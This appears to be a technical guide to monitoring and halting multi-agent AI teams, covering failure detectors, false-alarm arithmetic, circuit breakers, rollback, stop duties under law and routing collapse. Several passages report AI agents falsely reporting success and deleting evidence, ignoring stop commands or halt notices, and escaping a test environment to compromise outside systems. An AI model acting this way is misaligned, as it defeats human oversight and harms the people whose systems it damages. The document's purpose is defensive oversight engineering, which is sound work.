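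The test set contained 163 failed runs and 169 healthy ones. AgentForesight raised an alarm on 125 of the failed runs (77%), identified the exact step in 59.5%, and flagged four of the healthy runs (2.4%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used as a judge, caught 87% of the failed runs but also flagged 43% of the healthy ones. Only 40% of AgentForesight's alarms on failed runs came at the error, and another 35% came one step later, when the next agent might already have acted on it.

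AgentForesight takes about one second per call on a data-center chip, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes 26 seconds. If the example team's runs have 20 steps each, a judge that checks every step makes 20,000 calls a day. At May 2026 prices, those calls would cost about $59 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or 12% of the $500 the team normally spends. Waiting for each DeepSeek-V4-Pro verdict would add almost nine minutes to every run.

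These detection rates probably overstate how well AgentForesight would do in practice. About two-thirds of the failures in the full dataset came from injected errors, including all the programming failures. On web research and similar tasks, where most failures occurred naturally, it scored 49 out of 100 for finding the exact step, compared with 77 in mathematics and 79 in programming, though those tasks may also be harder. The healthy runs were unusually clean because Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had removed successful runs with tool errors or other visible flaws. Three of the four false alarms came from a checker that corrected itself during the run, as members of real systems often do.

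*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical detector built from autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on healthy runs reconstructs similar runs well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. One autoencoder receives each agent's running time, token use and number of tool calls. A second receives a numerical representation of the text the models write, and a third combines the two.

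They recorded more than 2,000 healthy runs for each application and tested the detector on 200 runs, half of them bad. Averaged over seven kinds of failure, the combined detector caught 76.8% of bad runs and flagged 26.7% of healthy ones. It took 0.057 seconds to reach a decision, compared with at least 8.4 seconds for the judges they tested. It did best on malicious web pages, where it caught 94% of bad runs and flagged 6% of healthy ones. It did worst on a poisoned database, where it flagged 65% of healthy runs but only 61% of bad ones. A language model that reviewed the flagged runs afterwards removed about 60% of the false alarms.

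None of these failures arose in ordinary work. Five were deliberate attacks, and the other two came from applications that Solomon and colleagues had designed to provoke made-up facts and biased answers. They chose the alarm threshold on data in which half the runs were bad, so the alarm is probably too sensitive for a system that rarely fails. Some changes to the application, such as replacing a tool, require retraining.

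Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, look for cascades instead of judging individual messages. For each pair of agents, their system estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict what the other does next, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It does this separately for messages, shared memory, tools and the way agents execute their steps, and combines the results in a matrix. The matrix's two largest singular values, *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, measure the strength of the two main patterns in which influence spreads. The monitor follows the gap between them:

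*g* = 1 − *λ*₂/*λ*₁

The monitor issues a warning when total influence grows, *λ*₁ rises and the gap *g* shrinks, which suggests that separate paths of influence have begun to reinforce each other. It confirms a cascade immediately if there is a strong enough path through the team and either the structure changes abruptly or influence spreads over several channels. Otherwise, it tracks the warning for 1/*g* turns, rounded up (four turns for a gap of 0.25), and confirms a cascade only if the warning persists for at least half of them. The monitor does not require training on earlier runs.

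The test used 558 attacks and 169 harmless scenarios in four frameworks. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, CASPIAN caught 86.8% of attacks in AutoGen, while a judge that read the complete run caught 71.3%. The paper reports 84.2% for another framework, LLM Debate, but its breakdown by type of attack gives 72% to 76%. The average over all settings, 79.0%, is therefore a safer figure. All the bad runs contained injected attacks meant to spread. An ordinary mistake such as C's outdated fee might not change the pattern of influence, because the orchestrator always relies on the searchers' findings.

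### Few failures, many false alarms

All three test sets contained far more bad runs than a working system should produce. Suppose 2% of the example team's 1,000 daily runs are bad, and a monitor catches 90% of them and flags 5% of healthy runs. It raises 18 true alarms (90% of 20) and 49 false ones (5% of 980), so only 27% of its alarms are right. If a share *π* of runs is bad, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the formula is:

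P(bad | alarm) = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The table applies it to the published rates, on the generous assumption that they would hold for this team.

| Monitor | Bad runs flagged | Healthy runs flagged | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| AgentForesight | 77% | 2.4% | 15 | 23 | 40% |
| CASPIAN | 79% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 24% |
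| LumiMAS | 77% | 26.7% | 15 | 262 | 6% |

On its own test set, 97% of AgentForesight's alarms were right. The drop to 40% comes entirely from the lower share of bad runs.

False alarms also add up when a monitor checks every step. If each check of a healthy run independently raises a false alarm with probability *f*, the chance of at least one in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.5% per step, the monitor flags 39% of healthy 100-step runs, or about 386 a day. To flag only 5% of them, the rate per step has to be about 0.05%. AgentForesight's 2.4% comes from a dataset whose runs averaged 11.5 steps. At the same rate per step, it would flag about 19% of healthy 100-step runs.

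Successive checks cover almost the same text, so false alarms tend to fall in the same runs and affect fewer runs than they would if the checks were independent. Operators should therefore measure false alarms per run, on runs of the usual length. They can also check less often, such as when work passes between agents and before any irreversible action. Ten such checks per run, each with a 0.5% false-alarm rate, flag about 5% of healthy runs.

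An overall false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate on one kind of task, so each kind needs its own measurement. Suppose a statistical detector flags 8 of 20 healthy tax runs because they look unusual, and 41 of the other 960 healthy runs. Its overall false-alarm rate is 5%, but its rate on tax runs is 40%.

### Matching alarms to responses

*Beyond Component Testing* lists four responses to an alarm: block the action, roll the run back, continue with reduced functions, or pass the case to a person. The choice depends on how often alarms are correct and how much harm a wrong response does. With 18 true and 49 false alarms a day, automatically stopping every flagged run is worthwhile only if a bad run does more than 2.7 times as much harm as stopping a healthy one. Halting a member agent is a much bigger step because it also affects later runs. Doing so at every alarm would cause up to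 49 unwarranted halts a day.

An automatic halt therefore needs an alarm that is almost never wrong, and it takes a lot of data to show that an alarm is this reliable. If a check raises no false alarms on *n* healthy runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Dubey's first two rules raised none on 127 runs, which is consistent with up to 23 false alarms a day for the example team. Another of Dubey's rules tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can return. It raised no false alarms on 1,825 runs, which limits them to fewer than two a day. To show that a rule would wrongly stop less than one run a day, the team would need about 2,900 healthy runs, which is three days of work.

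Rules this strict miss most failures. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), a rule that looks for repeated cycles of actions raised no false alarms on one set of programming runs but caught only 11.3% of the failures. Operators also need weaker alarms, with milder responses:

| Alarm | Response |
|---|---|
| The budget has run out, or a call keeps returning the same result | Halt the run automatically |
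| A message lacks a field, or a tool result has an impossible form | Reject it automatically and fetch it again, within the budget |
| A total is wrong, or a required step is missing | Return the work to the member once |
| A run looks unusual, a member often disagrees with members on other models, or its claims lack sources | Lower the member's weight for that kind of task if the pattern continues |
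| A judge reports a serious error, a safety check may have failed, or the alarm concerns the only member with an ability | Pause the run and ask a person |

Returning failed work to the agent can be effective. Dubey restored 55 failed runs to an earlier step and told the agent which check had failed, without giving the right value. This fixed 45% of them, while just rerunning the step fixed 16%. Returning the work does not help when the tool itself is broken, because the agent gets the same bad result.

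Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also restarted failed runs from the step that AgentForesight had identified, and 66% then succeeded. They did not test a restart without the diagnosis, so it is unclear how much the diagnosis contributed. In runs with an injected error, restarting before that step removes the error anyway.

When an alarm is uncertain, lowering the member's weight is a good response because the member keeps working, and its later results can show that the alarm was wrong. Lowering the tax specialist's weight would not help, though, because tax questions would go to searchers that answer them worse. A person should therefore review alarms about the specialist before anything changes.

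At five minutes per alarm, reviewing the 67 daily alarms takes about five and a half hours. A second, independent monitor with the same error rates can reduce this time. If it checks only the flagged runs and people see only those that both monitors flag, they receive about 16 true alarms and two or three false ones a day. The two monitors have to make different mistakes, or the second will confirm the first one's false alarms. Dubey simulated this arrangement with the error rates measured for the Gemini judge. The arrangement needed 6% as many calls as a judge that checked every step, but it kept only 43% of the detections.

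Judges in particular should not halt members on their own. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues advise against using AgentForesight's verdicts as "hard kill switches" and recommend graded responses or human review. The number of alarms needed to trip a circuit breaker is a separate choice.

### Who watches the monitor

Suppose a judge that runs on the same model as the members detects only 30% of the errors it would make itself but 90% of all others. If 10 of the 20 daily bad runs contain errors of the first kind, it catches 12 bad runs instead of the 18 expected at a 90% detection rate. Testing the judge on errors written by another model would still give a rate of 90%.

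Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue for an outside auditor for this reason. In their comparison, AgentForesight scored 66 at finding the exact step, while a self-reflection method using the same base model scored 23. However, both monitors used a Qwen model to judge runs by agents on GPT-5.4-mini. Since neither monitor was judging its own work, the result supports training a judge but doesn't show that the judge should be independent.

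A judge can also lose its independence during training. GPT-5.4, from the same family as the agents, helped select AgentForesight's healthy examples and located the errors in the natural failures it was trained on. AgentForesight may have learned some of that family's blind spots, although GPT-5.4 had the correct answers when it located the errors. Using a different model as the judge therefore only partly helps. Programs that recalculate results and people who check outcomes are more independent.

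The monitor also needs direct access to the members' work. If it reads only a searcher's summary, it can't detect that the source was out of date. In Venkatesh and colleagues' tests, restricting CASPIAN to messages between agents reduced its detection rate from 79.0% to 61.2%. The monitor should receive tool results and messages from the program that carries them, and the members should not be able to edit the log.

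A monitor that has stopped working raises no alarms, just as if there had been no failures. The example team expects about 67 alarms a day, so a day with none should set off an alarm. Checking a random sample of unflagged runs shows what the monitor misses, but slowly. With two bad runs among 933 unflagged ones, someone who checks 50 a day finds a bad one about every nine days. The operators can learn more quickly by injecting errors into test runs each day, including mistakes copied from real failures. They should also measure false alarms again on healthy runs after changing a model, tool or prompt.

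## Designing circuit breakers and other halts

An alarm about a failing member is useful only if the system acts on it. The standard mechanism for this in software engineering is the circuit breaker, which engineers developed for services that crash or stop responding. AI members can also return wrong answers on time, and a halt may interrupt them mid-action, so the design needs several changes.

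### The original design

Michael Nygard's *Release It!* (second edition, 2018), a guide to running software in production, popularized the circuit breaker pattern. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on programmer Martin Fowler's website, explains the problem the pattern solves. A program that calls a failed remote service waits until a time limit expires. If many programs wait at once, they can use up the memory and connections that other services need, and the failure spreads.

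A circuit breaker is a small program between the caller and the service. Its three states take their names from electrical circuits, where current flows only through a closed circuit:

- Closed: Calls go through, and the breaker counts failures. When the count reaches a threshold, the breaker trips, which means it opens.
- Open: The breaker rejects every call at once, without contacting the service.
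- Half-open: After a waiting time, the breaker lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again and the waiting time restarts.

In the article's example code, every success resets the count to zero, so the breaker trips only after five failures in a row. Such a breaker is slow to catch a member that fails often but not always. If the tax specialist failed 60% of its calls at random, the breaker would take about 30 calls on average to trip, or a day and a half.

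Microsoft's documentation page *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes a breaker that counts failures within a set period, called the failure window. The breaker closes only after several trial calls in a row succeed, because a service that has just recovered may fail again under full load. Operators should be able to open and close a breaker by hand.

A system can use both retries and a breaker, as long as the retries stop when the breaker opens. Retrying makes sense when the next call will probably succeed, but if it will probably fail, the system should use the breaker instead.

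Zou and colleagues (2024) use the name "circuit breaker" for a different method, which interrupts harmful output by acting on a model's internal representations.

### What counts as a failure

Ordinary failure detectors are built for components that either work or crash. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that an agent with a useless plan can still return HTTP 200, the web's code for success. Agents have also falsely reported success and deleted evidence, so a circuit breaker, like a monitor, needs records that agents can't change.

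A breaker for an AI member can use three kinds of evidence. Technical errors, such as timeouts, are immediate and reliable. Failed checks arrive during the task, but the check itself may be wrong. Wrong answers confirmed by people are strong evidence, but the confirmation may come days after the task. Each kind needs its own threshold. The 2014 article gives the example of a breaker that trips after ten timeouts but only three failed connections.

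Some failures, such as those caused by a garbled assignment, shouldn't count against the member. When several breakers trip at about the same time, operators should first look for a shared cause.

Breakers also need the right scope. Microsoft warns against using one breaker for several independent providers, because an outage at one would block the others. In the example team, an outage at the provider of searchers A and B should halt both and leave C running. A breaker for wrong answers should apply to one kind of task, so that a searcher that does badly on tax questions stops getting them but keeps its other work.

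### A threshold for the tax specialist

Common default settings would give the tax specialist no protection. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Policy Fine-tuning Best Practice* (2025) describes a breaker that trips when 10% of calls fail within 30 seconds, if there were at least 100 calls in that time. The specialist gets 20 calls a day, so this breaker would never trip. Microsoft considers less than one call per second too little traffic for a breaker, because failure rates from small samples are unreliable.

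The team can use a window of ten calls instead of a period of time. The specialist normally fails 10% of its calls, and ten calls take half a day. If a member fails each call independently with probability *f*, the chance of at least *k* failures in *n* calls is:

P(trip) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *f* ʲ (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* calls out of *n*. A year has 730 separate windows of ten calls, which gives these results:

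| Failures in ten calls that trip the breaker | False trips a year | Chance of catching a 60% failure rate in the first window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 99% |
| 4 | 9 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 83% |

With a threshold of five, the breaker has a 97% chance of catching the fault within two windows (one day). If it checked the last ten calls after every call, rather than in separate windows, it would trip falsely about four times a year.

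The best threshold also depends on the fallback. Searchers that take over the tax questions get half of them right. A specialist with a 60% failure rate gets 40% right, so halting it gains only one right answer in every ten questions, while halting a healthy specialist loses four in ten. If each trip diverts ten questions, false trips lose about 200 right answers a year at a threshold of three and about five at a threshold of five. The lower threshold's faster detection makes up for that loss only if breakdowns are very frequent. A breaker should trip only when the member is probably worse than its fallback.

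These figures assume that the breaker counts every wrong answer. If the team's checks detect only half of them, the breaker records a 60% failure rate as 30%, and a threshold of five trips it in the first window only 15% of the time. Lowering the threshold to three raises this to 62% but causes about eight false trips a year. Before setting the threshold, the team therefore has to measure what share of errors its checks detect.

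The trial call needs a change too, because a technically successful call doesn't show that the specialist has recovered. Even if someone checks the answer, a specialist that still fails 60% of the time passes a single trial 40% of the time. Ten test questions with known answers work much better. If the pass mark is eight, a healthy specialist passes 93% of the time and the faulty one 1%. The team can run the test at once, and no customer depends on the answers. A healthy specialist fails the test 7% of the time, so the breaker has to repeat it after a failure.

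### What to do after a trip

When a breaker trips, the interrupted task still needs an outcome. In the table, "shared state" means the findings, drafts and files that several members use.

| Response | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The cause is probably temporary, such as a timeout | It repeats a lasting fault or performs an action twice |
| Repair of shared state | A false statement has reached other members | The correction may be wrong too |
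| Fallback | Another member can do the job well enough | The answers get worse without anyone noticing |
| Partial result | The finished part is useful on its own | The customer overlooks what is missing |
| Full stop | Continuing could do harm | Unfinished actions remain |
| Human review | The next action is irreversible, or no other member can do the job | Delay and cost |

If searcher C has reported last year's $35 fee, a retry will probably find the same page. Fixing the error requires replacing the figure with a confirmed $45 and repeating every later step that used the old figure, including the draft and the check.

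For the tax specialist, the best fallback may be to wait. The 2014 article suggests putting credit card authorizations in a queue until the service returns, and the team could do the same with tax questions that aren't urgent. Many customers would prefer a correct answer tomorrow to one today that has an even chance of being wrong.

### Which faults a retry can fix

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu et al., 2026) tested recovery from five kinds of fault. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent worked through a chain of arithmetic steps, each using the result of an earlier one. The researchers injected the faults through the prompt and ran 30 trials of each. They then repeated the experiment with the same calculation presented as a loan approval.

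| Fault | Right final answer, arithmetic | Right final answer, loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| The assignment is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains false information | 0% | 0% |
| Subagents' results conflict | 0% | 0% |
| The agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed in the arithmetic version, the agent calculated by hand. The last three faults produced no error message, and the wrong value spread to every later step. Retrying reproduced these faults and only delayed their detection.

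In a further test, a model recovered from 67% of the less visible faults when it received the correct value from the previous step, and from 8% when it did not. The model could repair the damage if it had a trusted value, but it rarely noticed the problem by itself.

This was a small study with an artificial task. One agent played every role, so it wasn't a real multi-agent system, and all the models came from the Claude family. With no successes in 30 runs, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 10%, and Claude Opus 4.8 did recover from conflicting results in 10% of its runs. The faults also stayed in the prompt by design, so the experiment shows that retrying doesn't fix a lasting fault, but not how common such faults are in practice.

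Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested an orchestrator that matches its response to the fault. It retries after a timeout, rewrites invalid arguments, searches again if documents are out of date, and consults an independent source if the evidence conflicts. A verifier then checks the result. On 100 artificial tasks with varying rates of tool faults, this orchestrator succeeded in 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for retrying alone and 93.8% for starting over with a new plan. Its advantage was largest when it had few attempts:

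| Recovery attempts allowed | Matched response | New plan | Retry only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 88.2% | 85.3% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

With five attempts, retrying was almost as good and used fewer calls per task (2.24 compared with 3.25), mainly because it had no verifier. But in a test where tools returned wrong but plausible results without an error, the orchestrator gave wrong answers 17.6% of the time without the verifier and never with it. The verifier was tested only on errors from the study's own templates, so it would probably miss some in real use.

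Retrying did much better here than in OrchestraBench because Babu and Agrawal sampled the faults again for every attempt. Retrying alone completed 73% of the tasks with outdated documents, although a real search would often return the same documents again. The main tests also used fixed rules instead of a live model. In a small test with a live model, all three methods completed all of their 30 runs, so that test doesn't show which is best.

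The value of retrying depends mostly on what share of faults are temporary. Suppose 70% of a system's faults are temporary, and each retry of a temporary fault has a 20% chance of failing. One retry fixes 56% of all faults, three fix 69%, and no number of retries fixes more than 70%.

Results from real multi-agent frameworks are less encouraging for every method. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs of three frameworks on web tasks. Up to three complete reruns fixed 6.9% of the failures. Giving the system a critic's feedback before each rerun fixed only 3.7%.

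A single targeted repair fixed 20.15% of failures. Rules and a judge model identified a suspicious step, the system restored the run to that point, and the agent continued with an instruction that addressed the symptom. Intervening at the last step fixed only 1.3%, which is further evidence against blaming whichever component acted last. The study didn't separate the effect of finding the right step from the effect of the instruction.

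Rerunning can also turn a success into a failure. When Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. A rerun may even succeed without repairing anything. In one task about snowy New Year's Eves in Chicago, no attempt found the weather data, but one rerun guessed the accepted answer of 30%.

Restoring an earlier state helps only if that state is free of the error. Wang and colleagues concluded that local checkpoints would help in few of the 95 failed runs they studied. Errors usually entered early in those runs, so a recent checkpoint would often already contain them.

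### Halting in the middle of a task

A halt stops an agent from acting further, but it doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own state, such as its context and beliefs, from the changes it has made in the world. Restoring an earlier context doesn't cancel a payment the agent has made, and can even cause a second one, because the agent no longer has a record of the first.

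Database designers handle long tasks with a saga, a sequence of steps that each have a compensating action to undo them. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, apply this to agents. Suppose an agent has booked a flight and a hotel for a trip but can't get a car. Their system responds as follows:

1. A program between the agent and its tools has logged every call and its result.
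2. If the failure looks temporary, the program retries with pauses in between.
3. If that fails, a model looks for an alternative tool.
4. If there is no working alternative, the program undoes the completed actions, starting with those that depend on others.
5. It adds a report of what happened to the agent's context, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

On complex problems, this method took less time and fewer tokens than methods that leave recovery to a language model, by a factor of 1.5 to 8. However, if the system can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, which is risky. For example, it would treat sending an email as harmless because an email can't be unsent.

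It is safer to classify every action in advance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) divides actions into those that a system can undo fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group. Suppose the example team starts to file changes of address for its customers:

| Step | Can the team undo it? | What to do if a halt comes right after it |
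|---|---|---|
| Fill in the form | Fully, by deleting it | Save the form |
| Pay the $45 fee | Partly, because the office keeps $5 of a refund | Ask a person whether to submit the form or request a refund |
| Submit the form | No | Tell the customer what the office has received |

The team should finish all its checks before the payment, while a halt still does little harm. After the payment, completing the task may be better than stopping halfway, provided the form is correct.

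An error message doesn't prove that an action failed. If the connection breaks after the office has received the payment, the team gets an error even though the customer has paid. The team should look up the payment before trying again. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) adds that a local record of the request can't prevent a duplicate unless the receiving service also recognizes repeated requests. A refund can fail too, since it is a separate operation with its own permissions.

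Other members may already have used the halted member's work. If the tax specialist fails 60% of its calls, it gives about six wrong answers in the ten calls before its breaker trips. The orchestrator should find every task that used those answers, hold back the unsent drafts, and tell members to stop if they are waiting for the specialist. If several members have acted on the same files or accounts, undoing one member's actions may interfere with another's, so the program has to coordinate the reversals.

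Few systems support rollback yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Why the halt belongs in the runtime

A system can halt a model by asking it to stop or by no longer running it. The second method works through the runtime, the program that calls the models and carries out their tool requests.

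In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, reported that an agent running on OpenClaw software had ignored repeated commands to stop deleting emails. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue had told the agent to ask for approval first, but it lost this instruction when the software condensed its context. Yue had to end the program on the computer that ran it. The database describes an attempt to delete emails, while an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the number deleted in the hundreds. An approval rule enforced by the runtime would still have applied after the software condensed the context.

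*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested how agents respond to a halt notice during a server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of 40 runs. They acknowledged the notice every time it appeared in the conversation and never when it appeared in a tool's output, but they finished the check either way. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. These models are old, and newer ones may obey more often.

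In a comparison with six models, requests to stop ended 23% of runs, while a program that ended the loop when it detected the notice stopped all 120. The program's result was guaranteed if it worked as written, but the comparison shows why a halt should not depend on the model's cooperation.

A runtime can fail to stop an agent completely. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which a user interrupted a 30-second command. The runtime immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command kept running and completed its action in all three attempts. To prevent this, the runtime has to end the command and any processes the command started. It should also cancel open approval requests, and operators should withdraw the agent's access to outside services if the agent might still have work running there.

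When the agent resumes, it needs an accurate account of the halt. The runtime in that test reported that someone had denied a request when the stop had only closed it. A model given this message may abandon an action that the user still wants. The message should state whether the action never started, started but didn't finish, or was refused.

### Breakers for whole systems

Separate breakers for each agent can miss a problem that affects the whole system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes breakers for large markets in which AI agents trade services. A sudden rise in transactions, one group's control of most resources, or rapid creation of new tools could trigger them. Tiered responses would range from higher transaction costs or limits on individual agents to a pause of all nonessential activity. Normal operation would resume only after someone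 had analyzed the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

This is a proposal without a test, but the example team could use a smaller version:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One member makes three times its usual number of calls | Limit its calls |
| The tax specialist fails five calls out of ten | Open its breaker |
| Two breakers open within an hour | Accept no new tasks, finish the current ones and look for a shared cause |
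| The team makes a payment without approval | Stop everything and withdraw access to the payment service |

Stock markets have used tiered halts since the crash of October 1987. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, pauses again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. These rules paused trading four times in March 2020.

In January 2016, China introduced a stock market circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. On two of the first four trading days, prices reached the 7% limit within minutes of reopening, and the market closed early. Regulators then suspended the rule. One likely reason for the rapid falls is the magnet effect, in which traders hurry to sell because they expect a halt. Economists disagree about how strong this effect usually is.

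These cases suggest that the tiers in an AI system should be far enough apart for the first response to have time to work. Competing agents might also rush to act before a pause, which is one reason to follow Tomašev and colleagues in keeping details of the monitoring from agents. A pause gives human traders time to think, but agents will resume the same behavior unless someone uses the pause to find the cause.

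Restarting needs a plan as well. If the example team receives its 1,000 daily tasks evenly and pauses for two hours, 83 tasks will be waiting. Releasing them all at once could overload the searchers and trip their breakers again, so the team should let them in gradually.

A pause also has to reach work that agents have delegated. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tracking every process an agent has started or passed to others. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and 700 of them compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

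### The legal duty to allow a stop

The EU AI Act will require that people can interrupt a high-risk AI system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products.

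Perez argues that the Act leaves the hardest questions open, including who may stop a system and when, and what counts as a safe state. Perez reviewed 40 legal instruments and guidelines on AI in the United States, Europe and Asia and found that only seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what records to preserve or when the system may resume.

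Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents Perez retained, the models found no sign that anyone had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly technical for agentic systems and mostly legal or institutional for economic and social harms. A legal duty to stop a multi-agent system is therefore of little use unless its developers have built a way to stop every part of it.

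Governments can also halt the models that a team depends on. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until July 1. A team that ran entirely on Fable 5 would have been unable to work for more than two weeks. The example team would be better off because searcher C runs on a different model from A and B, but it should test in advance whether its orchestrator can run on another provider's model.

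## Preventing silent loss of capability

When a provider withdraws a model, everyone who depends on it finds out. Silent capability loss is harder to notice because, as Chen and colleagues point out in their work on OrchestraBench, a task that goes to the wrong place still gets a plausible-looking answer. It can happen in six ways:

| What goes wrong | What users get instead |
|---|---|
| A circuit breaker stays open after the fault has gone | The fallback's answer |
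| A member's weight stays low because it gets no tasks | The other members' answer |
| A router settles on one model | That model's answer to everything |
| An orchestrator stops delegating | The orchestrator's own work |
| A fallback takes over and nobody hears about it | A weaker answer without a label |
| Aggregation drops a correct answer | The answer that won the vote |

### Suppression that outlasts its cause

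With the breaker setting from the previous section (five failures in ten calls), the breaker for a healthy tax specialist trips about once a year. A short test would normally restore the specialist the same day. But the test may never run if the program that schedules it has stopped, or if someone opened the breaker by hand and forgot about it.

Earlier examples assumed that the searchers get half of the tax questions right, the rate expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. Suppose they get only 40% right when the questions also ask for amounts and dates, while the specialist gets 90%. With 20 tax questions a day, the team gives ten fewer right answers each day the breaker stays open.

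Some systems are designed to keep a capability suppressed after the message that triggered the suppression. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, when a safety filter flags a message to Claude Fable 5, an Opus model answers that message and all later ones until the user switches back. The weaker model can therefore end up answering many harmless messages because one was flagged.

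A low weight can become permanent too, since a member can regain weight only on tasks it receives. Suppose a router starts without any record and sends tax questions to the specialist as long as it has at least as many right answers as wrong ones. If the first answer is wrong, the specialist never gets another question. For a member that is right with probability *p*, where *p* is more than one half, the chance of being shut out at some point is:

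P(shut out) = (1 − *p*)/*p*

For the specialist, this probability is 11%, and nearly all of it comes from the first answer. Starting the record with two imaginary right answers reduces it to 0.14%. Without those added answers, the effects of bad luck last, while the effects of good luck are corrected because a member with too high a weight keeps working until its record shows how accurate it is.

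### Routers that settle on one model

*When Routing Collapses* (Lai and Ye, 2026) studies routers that choose among models of different prices under a per-query spending limit. On RouterBench, a benchmark with 11 models, the routers sent nearly every query to the strongest model, GPT-4, once the limit was high enough. A perfect router would have used GPT-4 for less than 20% of them. The routers collapsed in the same way on queries they had seen in training, so unfamiliar queries don't explain the problem.

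The cause is that the best models usually tie, with the top two doing equally well on 94.9% of the queries. A perfect router would then pick the cheaper model, but a real router compares estimated scores. These almost never tie exactly, so price rarely decides the choice, and the strongest model tends to have the highest estimate. When Lai and Ye added random noise to the true scores, even the perfect router chose GPT-4 more often. They then built a router that learns to rank the models instead of predicting their scores. It matched GPT-4's quality at about 17% lower cost than the best earlier router.

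This kind of collapse mainly wastes money, but a collapse onto the weakest model leads to wrong answers. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) shows how easily that happens. Garg and Sagtani labeled each query with the cheapest of four Gemma 4 models that could answer it fully, and the smallest was enough for 79.3% of the training queries. All three routers they trained then chose the smallest model almost every time. On 3,000 test queries, this produced 621 errors in which the chosen model was too small and one in which it was larger than necessary. A router trained on random numbers instead of the queries' features did just as well as the others.

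The loss can be large for a particular kind of question. On medical exam questions, the smallest model was right 43% of the time and the largest 83%. Garg and Sagtani found that giving rare labels more weight in training helps only partly. The retrained router recognized 55% of the queries that needed the largest model and about a tenth of those that needed one of the middle two. Its share of correct choices fell from 79% to 42%. This drop looks worse than it is because the score counts all wrong choices equally, even though sending an easy question to a large model wastes money while sending a hard one to a small model usually produces a wrong answer.

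The example team has the same problem in a more extreme form. A router that never calls the tax specialist still makes the right choice on 98% of tasks.

Zhang describes a related fault, one-dominant-agent collapse, in orchestrators trained by reinforcement learning. When all agents share one reward, the orchestrator can learn to send nearly all tasks to an agent that is only slightly better than average. Zhang found no general fix, although some debate systems partly avoid the problem by rewarding diversity. Zhang gives no figures for how often the collapse happens.

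A router can also miss an ability because it uses the wrong part of the request. Chen and colleagues tested a router that used only keywords and labels. It failed in all ten cases where these were missing or misleading, while a simple program that compared the words of the full description got all ten right. They chose the cases to be as hard as possible for keywords, but such requests do occur, such as "Can I deduct my van?", a tax question that doesn't contain the word "tax".

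An orchestrator can settle on one model without harm if the others add nothing, as is the case for many of the models that commercial routers choose among. Operators therefore need to know whether an unused model can do something the others can't.

### Orchestrators that stop delegating

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot AI's Kimi Team, describes "serial collapse", in which an orchestrator that could use subagents does all the work itself. Kimi's developers called this a common failure mode when they announced the model. They say training is difficult because feedback is late, rare and changeable.

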